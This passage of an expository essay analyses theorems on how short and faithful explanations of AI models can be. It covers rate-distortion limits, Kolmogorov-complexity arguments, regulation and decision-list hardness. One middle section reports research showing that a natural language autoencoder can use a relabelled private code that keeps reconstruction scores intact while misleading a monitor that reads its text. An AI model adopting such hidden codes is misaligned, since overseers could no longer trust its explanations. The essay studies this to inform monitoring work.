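where H_V(X) is the same minimum when the reader sees no message. If V contains every possible rule, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only rules that a person could apply, an encrypted text has almost no usable information, although it has as much mutual information with X as the plain text does. Decrypting it creates usable information, which is impossible for mutual information. In the same way, a good explanation can make usable what the bank's 5,569 weights already contain.

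This measure has two weaknesses as a proxy for comprehensibility. First, the minimum selects whichever rule in V works best with the code, so if V is broad enough to include someone who has learned a private code, that code gets the full score. Second, Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore the message, so usable information is never negative, and an explanation that misleads its readers scores zero, the same as a useless one.

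### Why a short explanation might invent detail

The requirement of a plausible copy is the closest to Blau and Michaeli's, since the formula is the same. It is a poor definition of comprehensibility because it captures plausibility but doesn't constrain the message. It still suggests why explanations with very little information might contain invented details. A decoder that must be perfectly realistic fills in whatever the message doesn't specify with something typical.

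Suppose the bank's records show which applicants the network refused but not why. The reason was debt in 40% of cases, a missed payment in 30%, a short credit history in 20% and low income in 10%. A clerk who writes "debt" on every notice is wrong 60% of the time. If the clerk has to produce a realistic mixture of reasons, the best method is to draw them at random in these proportions. The share of notices that are right is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the notices look more natural as a collection, but 70% of them are wrong.

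This is only an analogy for how a language model writes an explanation, because no theorem connects the model's training to a limit of this kind. The analogy is also imperfect because in image compression the decoder makes up detail after receiving the message, whereas a false claim in an explanation is already in the message.

A related result about memory does come with a proof. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) consider a model that has seen a set of unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers, and must store them in a limited number of bits. Perfect recall takes log₂ K bits per fact, so with ten possible answers, 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. If 96 facts have to share those bits, their formula implies that at least 26% of the model's answers about them will be wrong, even though it has seen every fact. With no bits, the figure is 90%. These errors occur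 because the model has too few bits and must answer anyway. Realism adds no error, because all the answers are equally common, as with the fair coin. So a low-rate explanation could invent details even without pressure to seem plausible.

### What any extra requirement does to the rate

One part of the compression result carries over to explanations in full. Take all the pairs of encoder and decoder whose distortion is at most D, and call this set A. Let C be the set of pairs that meet some further requirement. Then

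the lowest rate in both A and C ≥ the lowest rate in A

because the requirement removes candidates and never adds any. The lowest rate stays the same if at least one of the best pairs in A meets the requirement, and it rises if none of them does. (This assumes that some pair actually attains the minimum. If pairs only get arbitrarily close to it, the rate rises when all the remaining pairs stay at least some fixed distance above it.)

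The argument works equally well for human-like text, a fixed reader or a ban on the letter e, so we learn very little from it about comprehensibility. Proving that comprehensibility requires extra bits means showing that none of the shortest codes at a given level of faithfulness is comprehensible. Blau and Michaeli did the equivalent for realism by examining what the best decoder does with no bits. Doing the same for comprehensibility requires an assumption about the reader.

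The argument also concerns the best possible codes, which training may fail to find. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the extra reward for likely English raised the German score from 24.5 to 26.9. That doesn't contradict the inequality, because training without the extra reward had evidently stopped short of the best code. An experiment can therefore show readability and faithfulness improving together, or conflicting, without establishing whether there is a trade-off at the optimum.

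### Eight behaviours

A small example shows what each condition can detect. Suppose the bank's network refuses applicants for one of eight equally likely reasons, and an explainer has one fluent English sentence for each. Reporting the reason takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose the meanings are shifted by one place, so that the sentence about debt means a missed payment, the sentence about a missed payment means low income, and so on. A decoder trained with the explainer can still recover the correct reason, but a literal reader will get the wrong one.

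| Code | Bits | Trained decoder correct | Literal reader correct | Human-like text? | Realistic copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences with their ordinary meanings | 3 | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentences, meanings shifted | 3 | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Three-digit codes such as 101 | 3 | 100% | 12.5%, by guessing | No | Yes |
| No message, decoder picks a reason at random | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5%, by guessing | No text | Yes |

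The shifted code has the same rate and perfect reconstruction as the honest code, and it uses the same eight fluent sentences in the same proportions. Only the fixed reader tells them apart. The honest code is also one of the shortest perfect codes, so in this example meeting a literal reader's needs takes no extra bits.

Eight sentences can be matched with eight reasons in 8! = 40,320 ways. In 14,833 of these, no sentence keeps its ordinary meaning, so a literal reader is always wrong. In a random matching, one sentence keeps its meaning on average, so a literal reader does exactly as well as by guessing. Training that rewards only reconstruction does not favor the one matching in which every sentence keeps its ordinary meaning.

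The requirement does become a problem if the reader can't tell all eight messages apart. Suppose a loan officer can distinguish only four, perhaps because the sentences use financial terms that the officer confuses. Any single guess is right for at most one reason, so with four distinguishable messages the officer can identify at most four of the eight reasons and is right at most half the time. Random guessing doesn't help, and more text helps only if it lets the officer distinguish more messages. If the bank insists on 90% accuracy for this reader, no rate is high enough to achieve it.

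The 50% limit is the relevant one because a refusal notice has to make sense by itself. If the officer could decode refusals in long batches, the best codes for eight equally likely reasons would get only about 14% wrong at two bits per refusal, which is what four distinguishable messages carry. But such codes spread the information about each refusal over the whole batch.

### Reconstruction scores cannot detect the shuffle

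Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a general version of the shuffled sentences for NLAs. Let AV be the model that turns an activation into text and AR the model that turns the text back. A relabelling σ replaces every text with another text, never giving two texts the same replacement. Apply σ to everything that AV writes, and let AR undo σ before it reads. Then

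(AR∘σ⁻¹)∘(σ∘AV) = AR∘AV

where AR∘AV means running AV and then AR. Since σ and its inverse cancel, every activation leads to the same rebuilt vector as before. A score that depends on the pair only through AR∘AV, such as the fraction of variance explained, cannot change.

A companion proposition concerns a monitor M, meaning a person or program that reads the explanation and ranks several accounts of the model by how likely they are to be true. If J_M is the monitor's score, then

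J_M(σ∘AV) = J_{M∘σ}(AV)

Relabelling the text has the same effect as changing how the monitor interprets it. If the monitor's score depends at all on how it interprets the words, some relabelling will change that score without changing reconstruction. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee any level of success for a reader. A relabelling that swaps true claims with false rivals makes a monitor that reads the text literally choose the rivals. If the relabelling is random, the monitor does as well as it would with an unrelated text.

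The assumptions are mild, but they limit what the result covers. It applies only to scores that depend on the pair solely through AR∘AV, so it doesn't cover a test that gives AR a text from another writer or gives AV's text to another reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) swaps in an independent evaluator as the reader to identify private codes, in which reconstruction depends on wording whose stated content is false. The relabelling can also be any one-to-one exchange. Most of these would turn English into gibberish, which a fluency check would catch, but the check would miss an exchange between equally common, equally fluent sentences, like the one in the eight-reason example.

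Denamganaï also notes that the two scores may still correlate among the NLAs that training produces. The propositions show only that misleading pairs exist, not that they are common. As evidence that the problem can arise in practice, Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA from implausible explanations. It explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, while judges found 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one. Although the unusual NLA isn't a relabelling of the standard one, its reconstruction score barely reflects the difference in plausibility.

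Whether training ends in a private code can depend on where it starts. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses this in a game with two messages. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and a listener presses a button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so a speaker and listener who both swap the meanings of the two phrases can still earn the full reward. Let p be the probability that the speaker uses the phrase for the correct button, and q the probability that the listener obeys the phrase. Training raises p only while q is above one half, and raises q only while p is above one half.

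If p + q starts below 1, the pair completely swaps the meanings. For example, this happens when the listener obeys 70% of the time and the speaker uses the correct phrase 20% of the time, even though the listener started out closer to English. Jacob and colleagues also proved that the swap can be prevented by adding a second speaker who shares the listener but has a task in which the correct buttons are reversed. If both speakers start out the same, their initial effects on the listener cancel, and a listener that begins above one half keeps the English meanings. These proofs cover agents described by a single number each, so they are weak evidence about how often a large language model would drift.

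### Short messages and clear messages

The three bits in the eight-reason example measure only the choice among eight sentences. The sentence "Refused because monthly debt is too high." has 41 characters and takes 328 bits in an ordinary text file. The entropy of the message doesn't include this length, because it is calculated for a receiver who already has the list of sentences. Sending a code such as 101 instead removes almost all of the length, but the applicant then needs the list to understand the code.

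The shortest codes are unreadable because they leave no pattern in the digits. Suppose there are four reasons for refusal, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the bank writes them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The average length is 1.75 digits, which is exactly the entropy. In a long file of refusals, zeros and ones are equally common and earlier digits don't help predict the next one, so the file looks like a record of coin tosses. If it had any pattern, the bank could use it to shorten the file further.

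*An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) gives an exact version of this for codes in which no code word is the beginning of another, applied to a typical infinite sequence from the source. The average code word length equals the entropy if and only if the output is Martin-Löf random, meaning it passes every algorithmic test for patterns.

Most practical codes only come close to the entropy. *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical and Quantum Information Theory* (2016) describes the idea that their output is also close to random as folklore. The information theorist Te Sun Han found that this idea holds if the departure from randomness is measured per symbol, but fails under a stricter measure that compares the whole output with truly random digits. A nearly optimal message may therefore contain detectable patterns, even though its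 departure from randomness per symbol is very small.

Human readers rely on patterns, partly to recover from mistakes. A reader who sees "monthly dept is too high" can still work out the reason. If eight reasons are coded as three binary digits, every possible string is in use, so misreading one digit turns one valid reason into another. Adding a fourth digit lets the reader notice a single mistake, but recovering the right reason despite that mistake takes six digits. The message is then twice as long, but its entropy is still three bits, so comprehensibility reduces compactness here only if compactness is measured by length rather than entropy.

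Extra length helps only if the added text is useful to the reader. Most applicants would find a refusal notice harder to understand if a page of standard legal text came before the reason.

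## Must a short explanation of a complex model be wrong somewhere?

People can read only so much, so it matters how short an explanation can get before it has to misstate the model. The simplest answer comes from counting. There is one binary string of length 0, and there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

strings of k bits or fewer. In any given language a string describes at most one function, so at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have descriptions that short.

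Suppose a model gives a yes/no answer based on ten yes/no inputs. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a table of 1,024 yes/no entries records everything the model does. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. Explanations of up to 100 bits can describe fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them, which is less than one in 2⁹²³, so almost every model of this kind has no correct explanation that short.

Allowing some errors helps, because one explanation can then serve for many similar tables. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the estimate needed here. At most about 2⁴⁸⁰ tables differ from a given table in 10% of the entries or fewer, where 480 is 1,024 times the entropy of a yes/no quantity with probability 0.1. Covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ tables therefore takes about 2⁵⁴⁴ explanations, and a typical table needs about 544 bits. Other error rates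 work the same way:

| Entries that may be wrong | Bits needed for a typical table |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,024 |
| 1% | 941 |
| 5% | 731 |
| 10% | 544 |
| 25% | 193 |
| 50% | 0 |

Each figure is 1,024 times the rate-distortion function of a fair coin, since a typical table looks like a record of 1,024 coin tosses. With 100 bits, the best explanation of a typical table gets about 32% of the entries wrong. Always answering "no" gets about half wrong.

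Trained models, however, are not random functions. If each of the 20 inputs to the bank's network is treated, for simplicity, as a yes/no question, listing the network's output for every possible input would take 1,048,576 bits. Its weights take up only 178,208 bits, about 17% as many, and they describe the network exactly once a few lines are added on how they connect. By the same count, hardly any function has such a short description, so the network isn't typical and the figures in the table don't apply to it. Counting can't establish how much shorter its description could be.

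The count holds in every description language, but the language determines which functions get the short descriptions. Switching programming languages can change Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, which hardly matters for a file of a billion bits but could exceed the length of a 512-bit rule. A language with a single word for "the bank's network" would make the network very simple to describe, but the word would be useless to anyone who didn't already know the network.

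### The complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, avoids the question of what is typical by starting from one particular model f. An explanation is another function g that approximates f, and its length is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes it. Two functions then describe the trade-off:

ε(k) = the lowest error of any explanation of at most k bits

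κ(δ) = the fewest bits with which an explanation can keep the error to δ or less

The error can be the average over inputs or the largest on any input. Vereshchagin and Vitányi study the equivalent of κ for a single string of bits, which could be a model's table of answers.

Rao's main result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

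The theorem holds for trained models as well as random functions, so the objection to the counting argument doesn't apply to it. But it does little more than restate the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and it guarantees only one wrong answer. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between explainability and capability. Capability doesn't appear in the theorem, though, and complexity is a poor substitute for it. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end could be very short, although it would take far too long to run.

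### One wrong answer or many?

Rao also gives a minimum size for the error. Any explanation less complex than the model must have an error at least as large as the smallest distance between one of the model's outputs and a different output. For yes/no decisions this distance is 1, the largest possible error, but for scores with six decimal places it is only 0.000001. The result also applies only to worst-case error, which for yes/no decisions is 1 whether the explanation is wrong about one applicant or all of them.

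A lower bound on worst-case error gives no useful lower bound on average error, because the average can be far smaller. Suppose a model applies the bank's two-line rule to all but 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applicant profiles, with the exceptions scattered at random. There are about 2¹¹⁴⁷⁰ ways to choose the exceptions, so a typical model of this kind takes about 11,500 bits to describe, while the rule takes 512. Although the rule is much shorter, it is wrong about fewer than one profile in a thousand.

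The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine the average error. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove this much more generally. For long strings, they show that the error can fall in almost any pattern as the description gets longer, provided one extra bit never helps by more than a bit's worth. In one of their examples, the best description with just under 8% as many bits as the string gets a third of the string wrong, while a slightly longer one gets only a sixth wrong. Reducing the error further once again takes many more bits.

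A theorem by Rao seems to rule out such jumps, since it states that, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the one before. Rao takes this as support for stopping at the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. However, the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this pattern begins. The pattern holds trivially once an explanation may be as long as the model's own shortest description, because the lowest error is then zero and stays zero. The theorem therefore implies nothing about the short explanations that people would want to read.

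Rao also makes three claims about average error, and all of them need correction:

- Rao states that an explanation with zero average error needs K(f) bits. This fails if some inputs never occur. A model might be simple for all real applicants and complicated only for impossible ones, such as a retired newborn, and a short explanation would then have no average error.
- Another theorem gives a minimum average error for explanations with fewer bits than the model's output reveals about its input. The proof assumes that a short program can have only a few different outputs. A model that copies its input is a counterexample, since a very short program reproduces it exactly for inputs of any length.
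- For random yes/no functions, Rao claims that an explanation must get at least a quarter of the entries wrong until it is nearly as long as the table. The calculation supports this only up to about 18% of the table's length. An explanation that stores 60% of the entries and answers "no" for the rest gets only about 20% wrong.

The corrected version of the third claim agrees with the count for ten inputs, where allowing 25% errors reduces the length to 193 bits, or 19% of the table. So there is an average-case bound for typical functions and a worst-case bound for every function. Neither bound shows that a short explanation of a particular trained network must have a substantial average error.

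### Smooth models and local explanations

Many models output a score that changes gradually. Rao calls a model L-Lipschitz if moving a distance s in the space of inputs changes the output by at most L × s. To explain such a model, one can divide the input space into small cubes and store the model's output at the centre of each. The number of cubes needed for a worst-case error of δ gives

κ(δ) = O((L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ))

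where d is the number of inputs and O(…) means "at most some constant times this", with a constant that may depend on d. Take L = 1 and δ = 0.1, with each input scaled to run from 0 to 1. A model with two inputs needs 64 squares. A model with 20 inputs needs about 10²⁷ cubes.

The formula gives an upper limit on the length of an explanation, so it does not establish Rao's conclusion that explanations of smooth models grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The limit is the length of one rather wasteful kind of explanation, and a better kind may be far shorter. If the bank's network satisfied these conditions, its weights would be a perfect explanation of it, 178,208 bits long.

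To show that the exponential length is unavoidable, Rao offers a lower bound on length for every L-Lipschitz function. Rao divides the input space into regions, where the output can vary by at most L times the region's diameter, but then treats this maximum as a minimum. The bound fails for a model that gives everybody the score 0.5, which is L-Lipschitz for every L and can be explained with one number.

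A correct version of the argument exists for the hardest smooth functions. Suppose the input space is again divided into cubes, and each function has either a small peak or a small dip in each cube. With four cubes along each of 20 sides, there are 4²⁰ cubes, or about a trillion. If L = 1, each peak or dip can be 0.125 high, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of two different functions. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such functions, so most of them need explanations about a trillion bits long. The bank's network can't be one of these, because its weights describe it in far fewer bits.

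Real data may also occupy only a small part of the input space. Rao argues that if a model has 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper limit is 10 instead of 1,000. The argument holds only if the model is smooth and the surface itself has a short description, but it is a plausible reason why real models may be easier to explain than the general formula suggests.

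Local explanations should be easier still, because they need to be right only near one input. Rao's theorem for this case states that an explanation of a smooth model within distance r of an input needs only O(log(Lr/δ)) bits, with no exponential growth. This is essentially correct when r is at most δ/L, because the output barely changes and one stored value is enough. For larger r, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)ᵈ regions and describes a program that finds the right region and returns "the appropriate constant". Rao counts the bits for r, δ and L but not those for the constants, which number about 3.5 billion with 20 inputs, L = 1, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.3.

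The program could calculate the constants from the model instead of storing them, but then it would have to contain the model. A better proof couldn't establish the theorem either. If the neighbourhood grows to include every possible input, the local explanation becomes a global one, and the functions with peaks and dips need far more than a logarithmic number of bits as δ shrinks.

A local explanation never needs to be longer than a global one with the same worst-case error, and one number is enough for a very small neighbourhood. For a refused applicant, that explanation would be "you and everyone almost identical to you score about 0.9". This is short and faithful, but it doesn't tell the applicant why. Methods such as LIME use a sloping function instead of a constant because the slope shows which inputs matter, but Rao's theorem doesn't cover how accurate that slope is.

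### The regulatory trilemma

Rao applies these results to law. The central claim, a trilemma, is that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. The proof assumes that people can understand descriptions of at most k_human bits. A model with unrestricted capabilities can be far more complex than that, so every explanation of it within the limit must be wrong somewhere. Rao then states that this error is not negligible for sufficiently complex models.

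That last step doesn't follow. The only lower bound on the error is the smallest distance between two outputs, which doesn't grow with the model's complexity. If "negligible" means "never wrong", the trilemma holds for any model whose complexity exceeds k_human, but if it means "wrong about fewer than one applicant in a thousand", the two-line rule with 1,000 exceptions is a counterexample. The proof also equates capability with complexity, which the chess program shows to be a mistake.

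Rao argues that several existing rules may be impossible to satisfy because they call for both interpretability and accuracy. These include Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and guidance on credit models from the US Federal Reserve and Singapore's monetary authority. Rao makes a similar argument about the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices. But a refusal notice can accurately state the main reasons for one decision without reproducing every decision the model makes. The theorem would apply to a law that required a complete description of a model within a fixed number of bits, and none of these rules, as Rao describes them, does that. The argument about credit models also relies on the formula for smooth functions, which gives only an upper limit.

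Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the trilemma. Regulators could limit how complex a model may be, accept a stated amount of error in explanations, or stop requiring that people be able to understand the whole model. Rao recommends that rules specify acceptable levels of error and complexity, with stricter standards for riskier uses and different explanations for different purposes. This is sensible even if the exact trade-off is unknown, because "explainable" means little unless a rule states who must be able to understand the explanation and how accurate it must be.

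### Performance in a complex environment

A second impossibility theorem brings in how well the model does its job. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four conditions cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. They call this a quadrilemma and define its parts as follows:

- The environment is complex if C(y|x) is large on average. This is the length of the shortest program that outputs the right answer y when given the input x.
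- Performance is good if −log₂ Q(y|x), the logarithm of the model's perplexity, is small on average. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
- An explanation for input x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.
- An interpretable explanation must be short. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, but not sufficient.

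If B is the length of the explanation in bits, their theorem states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + B + 2 log₂(B + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the answer. The same inequality holds for averages over an environment.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that produces the right answer. A completely faithful explanation is enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. These probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each answer and as long as its probability. Specifying a point inside the right answer's segment takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, because shorter segments need more digits. The explanation, the point and a fixed decoding program are together enough to produce y from x, so their total length can't be less than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does this. The term 2 log₂(B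 + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

Suppose the right answers have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's average log-perplexity is 200 bits. Ignoring the constant, B + 2 log₂(B + 1) must be at least 800, so the explanation needs about 781 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 112 characters of plain English, or one longish sentence.

The inequality sets a modest requirement, never much more than the length of the answer itself, because a program can always produce an answer by quoting it. C(y|x) is therefore at most the length of y plus a constant. A 300-word answer takes about 12,000 bits as plain text. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model with 7 billion weights takes 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, which is far too much for anyone to read. Their theorem doesn't show that a completely faithful explanation of the model's response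 to one question must be anywhere near that long.

Suzuki and Wang note that a global explanation, which must work for every input, must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant. One input could be a list of 10,000 unrelated factual questions whose answers take 10 bits each. If the model answers all of them correctly and with certainty, a completely faithful global explanation needs about 100,000 bits, because it has to contain the facts. This seems to be the most convincing use of the theorem. Still, someone who wants to understand the model may be satisfied with "it recalls the answers from its training data".

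### When the model is as good as possible

The inequality limits the explanation only if the model's log-perplexity is well below the complexity of the answers. Three small environments show how much this can vary, even when the model matches the true probabilities exactly:

| Right answer | Average complexity | Log-perplexity of the best model | Bits of explanation required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
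| 1,000 new coin tosses each time | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 800 fixed patternless bits, then 200 new coin tosses | about 1,000 | 200 | about 781 |
| 1,000 fixed patternless bits | about 1,000 | 0 | about 981 |

In the first environment, "every sequence is equally likely" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible model. The environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's definition, so the quadrilemma can hold only because this model's performance counts as poor under their theorem. They define good performance as giving the right answer a high probability, which even a perfect model may be unable to do. For example, many answers are acceptable when the task is to write a story, so no model can be nearly certain of the one that a particular person wrote.

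Suzuki and Wang recognise that their result would be trivial if average complexity always equalled entropy. A model's average log-perplexity can't be lower than the entropy of the answers, so the inequality would hold with an explanation of any length. Their Proposition 7 shows that complexity and entropy can differ, using an environment like the third one, where the entropy is zero but the complexity can be arbitrarily large. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point with a source that sends only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, although both messages can be arbitrarily complex.

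*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the range between these extremes. For a computable probability distribution P, the average complexity of the outcomes lies between the entropy H(P) and H(P) + K(P), up to a constant. If the model matches P, the minimum explanation length required by the theorem is therefore somewhere between zero and about K(P) bits. But a completely faithful explanation of P always needs about K(P) bits, by the definition of K, so in this case the theorem never gives a stronger bound than the definition does and may give a much weaker one.

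The theorem is useful because it connects explanation length to the environment instead of the model. Suzuki and Wang show why the more obvious connection, through the complexity of the true distribution, doesn't work. They start with a simple distribution and shift a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another that has an extremely long description. Any exact description of the new distribution reveals that second outcome, so the new distribution is extremely complex. Yet the original distribution, used as an explanation of the new one, would be far shorter and almost perfectly accurate on average. This is further evidence that a complexity gap doesn't imply a noticeable average error.

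Whether real language is more like coin tosses or fixed patternless bits is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang conjecture that no short program could produce good text, because text generation worked poorly until large models arrived. They acknowledge that nobody can confirm this by calculation. The history is some evidence for the conjecture, but a short program may exist that nobody has found.

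### Explanations that are nearly faithful

Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. An explanation that gave every probability to within 0.1% would not meet their definition. They leave partial faithfulness to future work. They conclude from the quadrilemma that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is reasonable, though few people who ask for an explanation want the exact probability of every possible output.

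The inequality does constrain less faithful explanations, provided that they make predictions of their own, because such an explanation is itself a model and is completely faithful to itself. In the environment with 1,000 bits of complexity, a 300-bit explanation must have an average log-perplexity of at least about 683 bits, again ignoring the constant, compared with 200 bits for the model being explained. For 100-word answers, that is at least about 6.8 bits per word for the explanation and 2 for the model.

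This limit on average error holds even if an explanation isn't required to be completely faithful. It depends on the measure of error, because log-perplexity heavily penalises an explanation for giving the right answer a low probability. It doesn't apply to a list of important features or a sentence about the model's reasons, since neither assigns probabilities to answers.

### Shortness in place of comprehensibility

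Neither theorem includes a model of a human reader. Rao defines an explanation as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k, and describes this complexity as the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. This assumption is implausible, because the perfect chess program is short, but reading it wouldn't help anyone predict its next move. Rao lists finding complexity measures that better fit human thinking as an open problem.

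Suzuki and Wang make a more careful argument, assuming only that an explanation must be short for people to understand it. This is enough for an impossibility proof, because if no short explanation is completely faithful, no comprehensible one is either. To support the assumption, they estimate that someone reading day and night at 238 words per minute would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with a billion weights in the usual 16-bit format would take four years to read. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

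They also consider the objection that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, so a model with no short explanation has no long, regular one either. This is right when the reader has to take in the whole explanation. But people can also use a long text without reading all of it, as the loan officer does when looking up one applicant in the forty-line rule list. The limit on the length of global explanations is therefore less strict than the reading and memory figures suggest.

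An explanation can meet those limits and still not help its reader. The bank's weights would take about 23 minutes to read at that speed and would fit within the memory record, but they would be useless to the loan officer.

Requiring an explanation to be comprehensible, like adding any other requirement, can only raise the minimum length, and neither theorem shows by how much. Measuring the increase requires restricting explanations to forms that people can read, such as small decision trees, and comparing the best of these with the best explanation of any kind.

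## What has been proved for particular kinds of explanation?

Most theorems about explanations handle comprehensibility by requiring the explanation to be a list of inputs, a shallow decision tree or a set of scores that add up, and assuming that people can read these. This avoids having to model the reader. The theorems can also be sharper than limits on description length because they compare the model with a definite set of alternatives.

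A proven limit on decision trees is not a limit on explanations in general. Suppose a model rejects applicants who have an odd number of 20 possible problems. That sentence describes the model completely. To match the model exactly, a decision tree that checks one problem at a time must check all 20 on every path, which gives it 1,048,576 endpoints. A tree that checks at most 19 problems on any path is right for exactly half of all combinations. Suzuki and Wang point out that trees and lists can miss simplifications that come from reusing a subroutine. Counting the problems is one such simplification.

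### Lists of inputs

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat a list of inputs as a compressed description of one case. Like *Zorro*, they keep the listed inputs and fill in the rest at random, but their distortion depends on how far the model's score moves, not on whether its prediction changes:

D(S) = average of ½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²

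R(ε) = the smallest number of inputs in any list S with D(S) ≤ ε

Φ(x) is the score for the actual case, and y is the case after the random filling. The rate is measured in inputs instead of bits.

Suppose a model refuses applicants who have high debt together with a missed payment, a short credit history or both. It refuses an applicant with high debt and a missed payment but a long history. If a coin toss fills each gap, the possible lists compare as follows:

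| Inputs kept | Still refused | D(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5% | 0.3125 |
| Debt | 75% | 0.125 |
| Missed payment | 50% | 0.25 |
| Credit history | 25% | 0.375 |
| Debt and missed payment | 100% | 0 |
| Debt and credit history | 50% | 0.25 |
| Missed payment and credit history | 50% | 0.25 |
| All three | 100% | 0 |

One input is enough if the allowed distortion is at least 0.125, while zero distortion requires two. Adding the credit history to the debt makes the explanation worse, because a long history counts in the applicant's favour. In ordinary rate-distortion theory, extra information can't hurt because the decoder makes the best use of it. Here the decoder is fixed and fills in the unlisted inputs at random, whatever the list contains. A person, however, would guess that something else was wrong too if told that the model refused someone with high debt and a long history.

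The result also depends on how the gaps are filled. If each problem affects only 10% of applicants and the filling reflects this, keeping only the debt preserves the refusal 19% of the time instead of 75%. Setting the gaps to zero can be worse. *Zorro* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when its inputs add up to zero or more. The output is still 1 when every input is set to zero, so an empty list of inputs looks like a perfect explanation. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* that random filling can produce cases unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour means little. They suggest using a generative model to fill the gaps realistically.

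A computer can find the shortest list by trying every possible list with every combination of values for the inputs left off it. This takes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs of the model for 20 yes/no inputs, and about 10³⁷⁴ runs for an image of 784 black or white pixels.

Macdonald and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for a class called NP^PP, whose problems combine a search with a count. Here the search is among exponentially many lists, and checking one list means counting how many of the exponentially many fillings preserve the decision. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in the class, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

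Even finding a list close to the shortest is hard in the worst case. A list of all d inputs is at most d times as long as the shortest one. Macdonald and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a list within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their proof converts a logic puzzle into a model and a case to explain. If the puzzle has a solution, a short list is enough to preserve the model's decision. If it has none, every list that preserves the decision is very long. An algorithm that reliably came close to the shortest list would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution.

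A short, faithful explanation may therefore exist that no one can find in a reasonable time. The proof concerns the worst case, though, and trained networks need not resemble networks that encode logic puzzles. Macdonald and colleagues' practical method gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce distortion plus a penalty on their sum. In their tests on two sets of images, it did better than established methods, particularly for short explanations.

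Lists that look perfect on a sample can also contradict each other elsewhere. Consider four decisions:

| Applicant | High debt | Guarantor | Short history | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| B | No | No | No | Approved |
| C | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Approved |

A and B differ only in debt, so any explanation of A's refusal has to mention debt, and "high debt" is enough for this sample. By the same reasoning, "has a guarantor" explains D's approval. But both explanations apply to a new applicant with high debt and a guarantor, and they imply opposite decisions. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method that explains cases by their own features can always give an explanation, leave out every feature the sample doesn't require, and avoid such contradictions.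 In the example, "high debt and no guarantor" and "a guarantor and low debt" are consistent, but each needs one extra feature.

### Scores that add up

Many methods remove inputs, watch how the output changes, and give each input a score. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that three properties of such explanations conflict:

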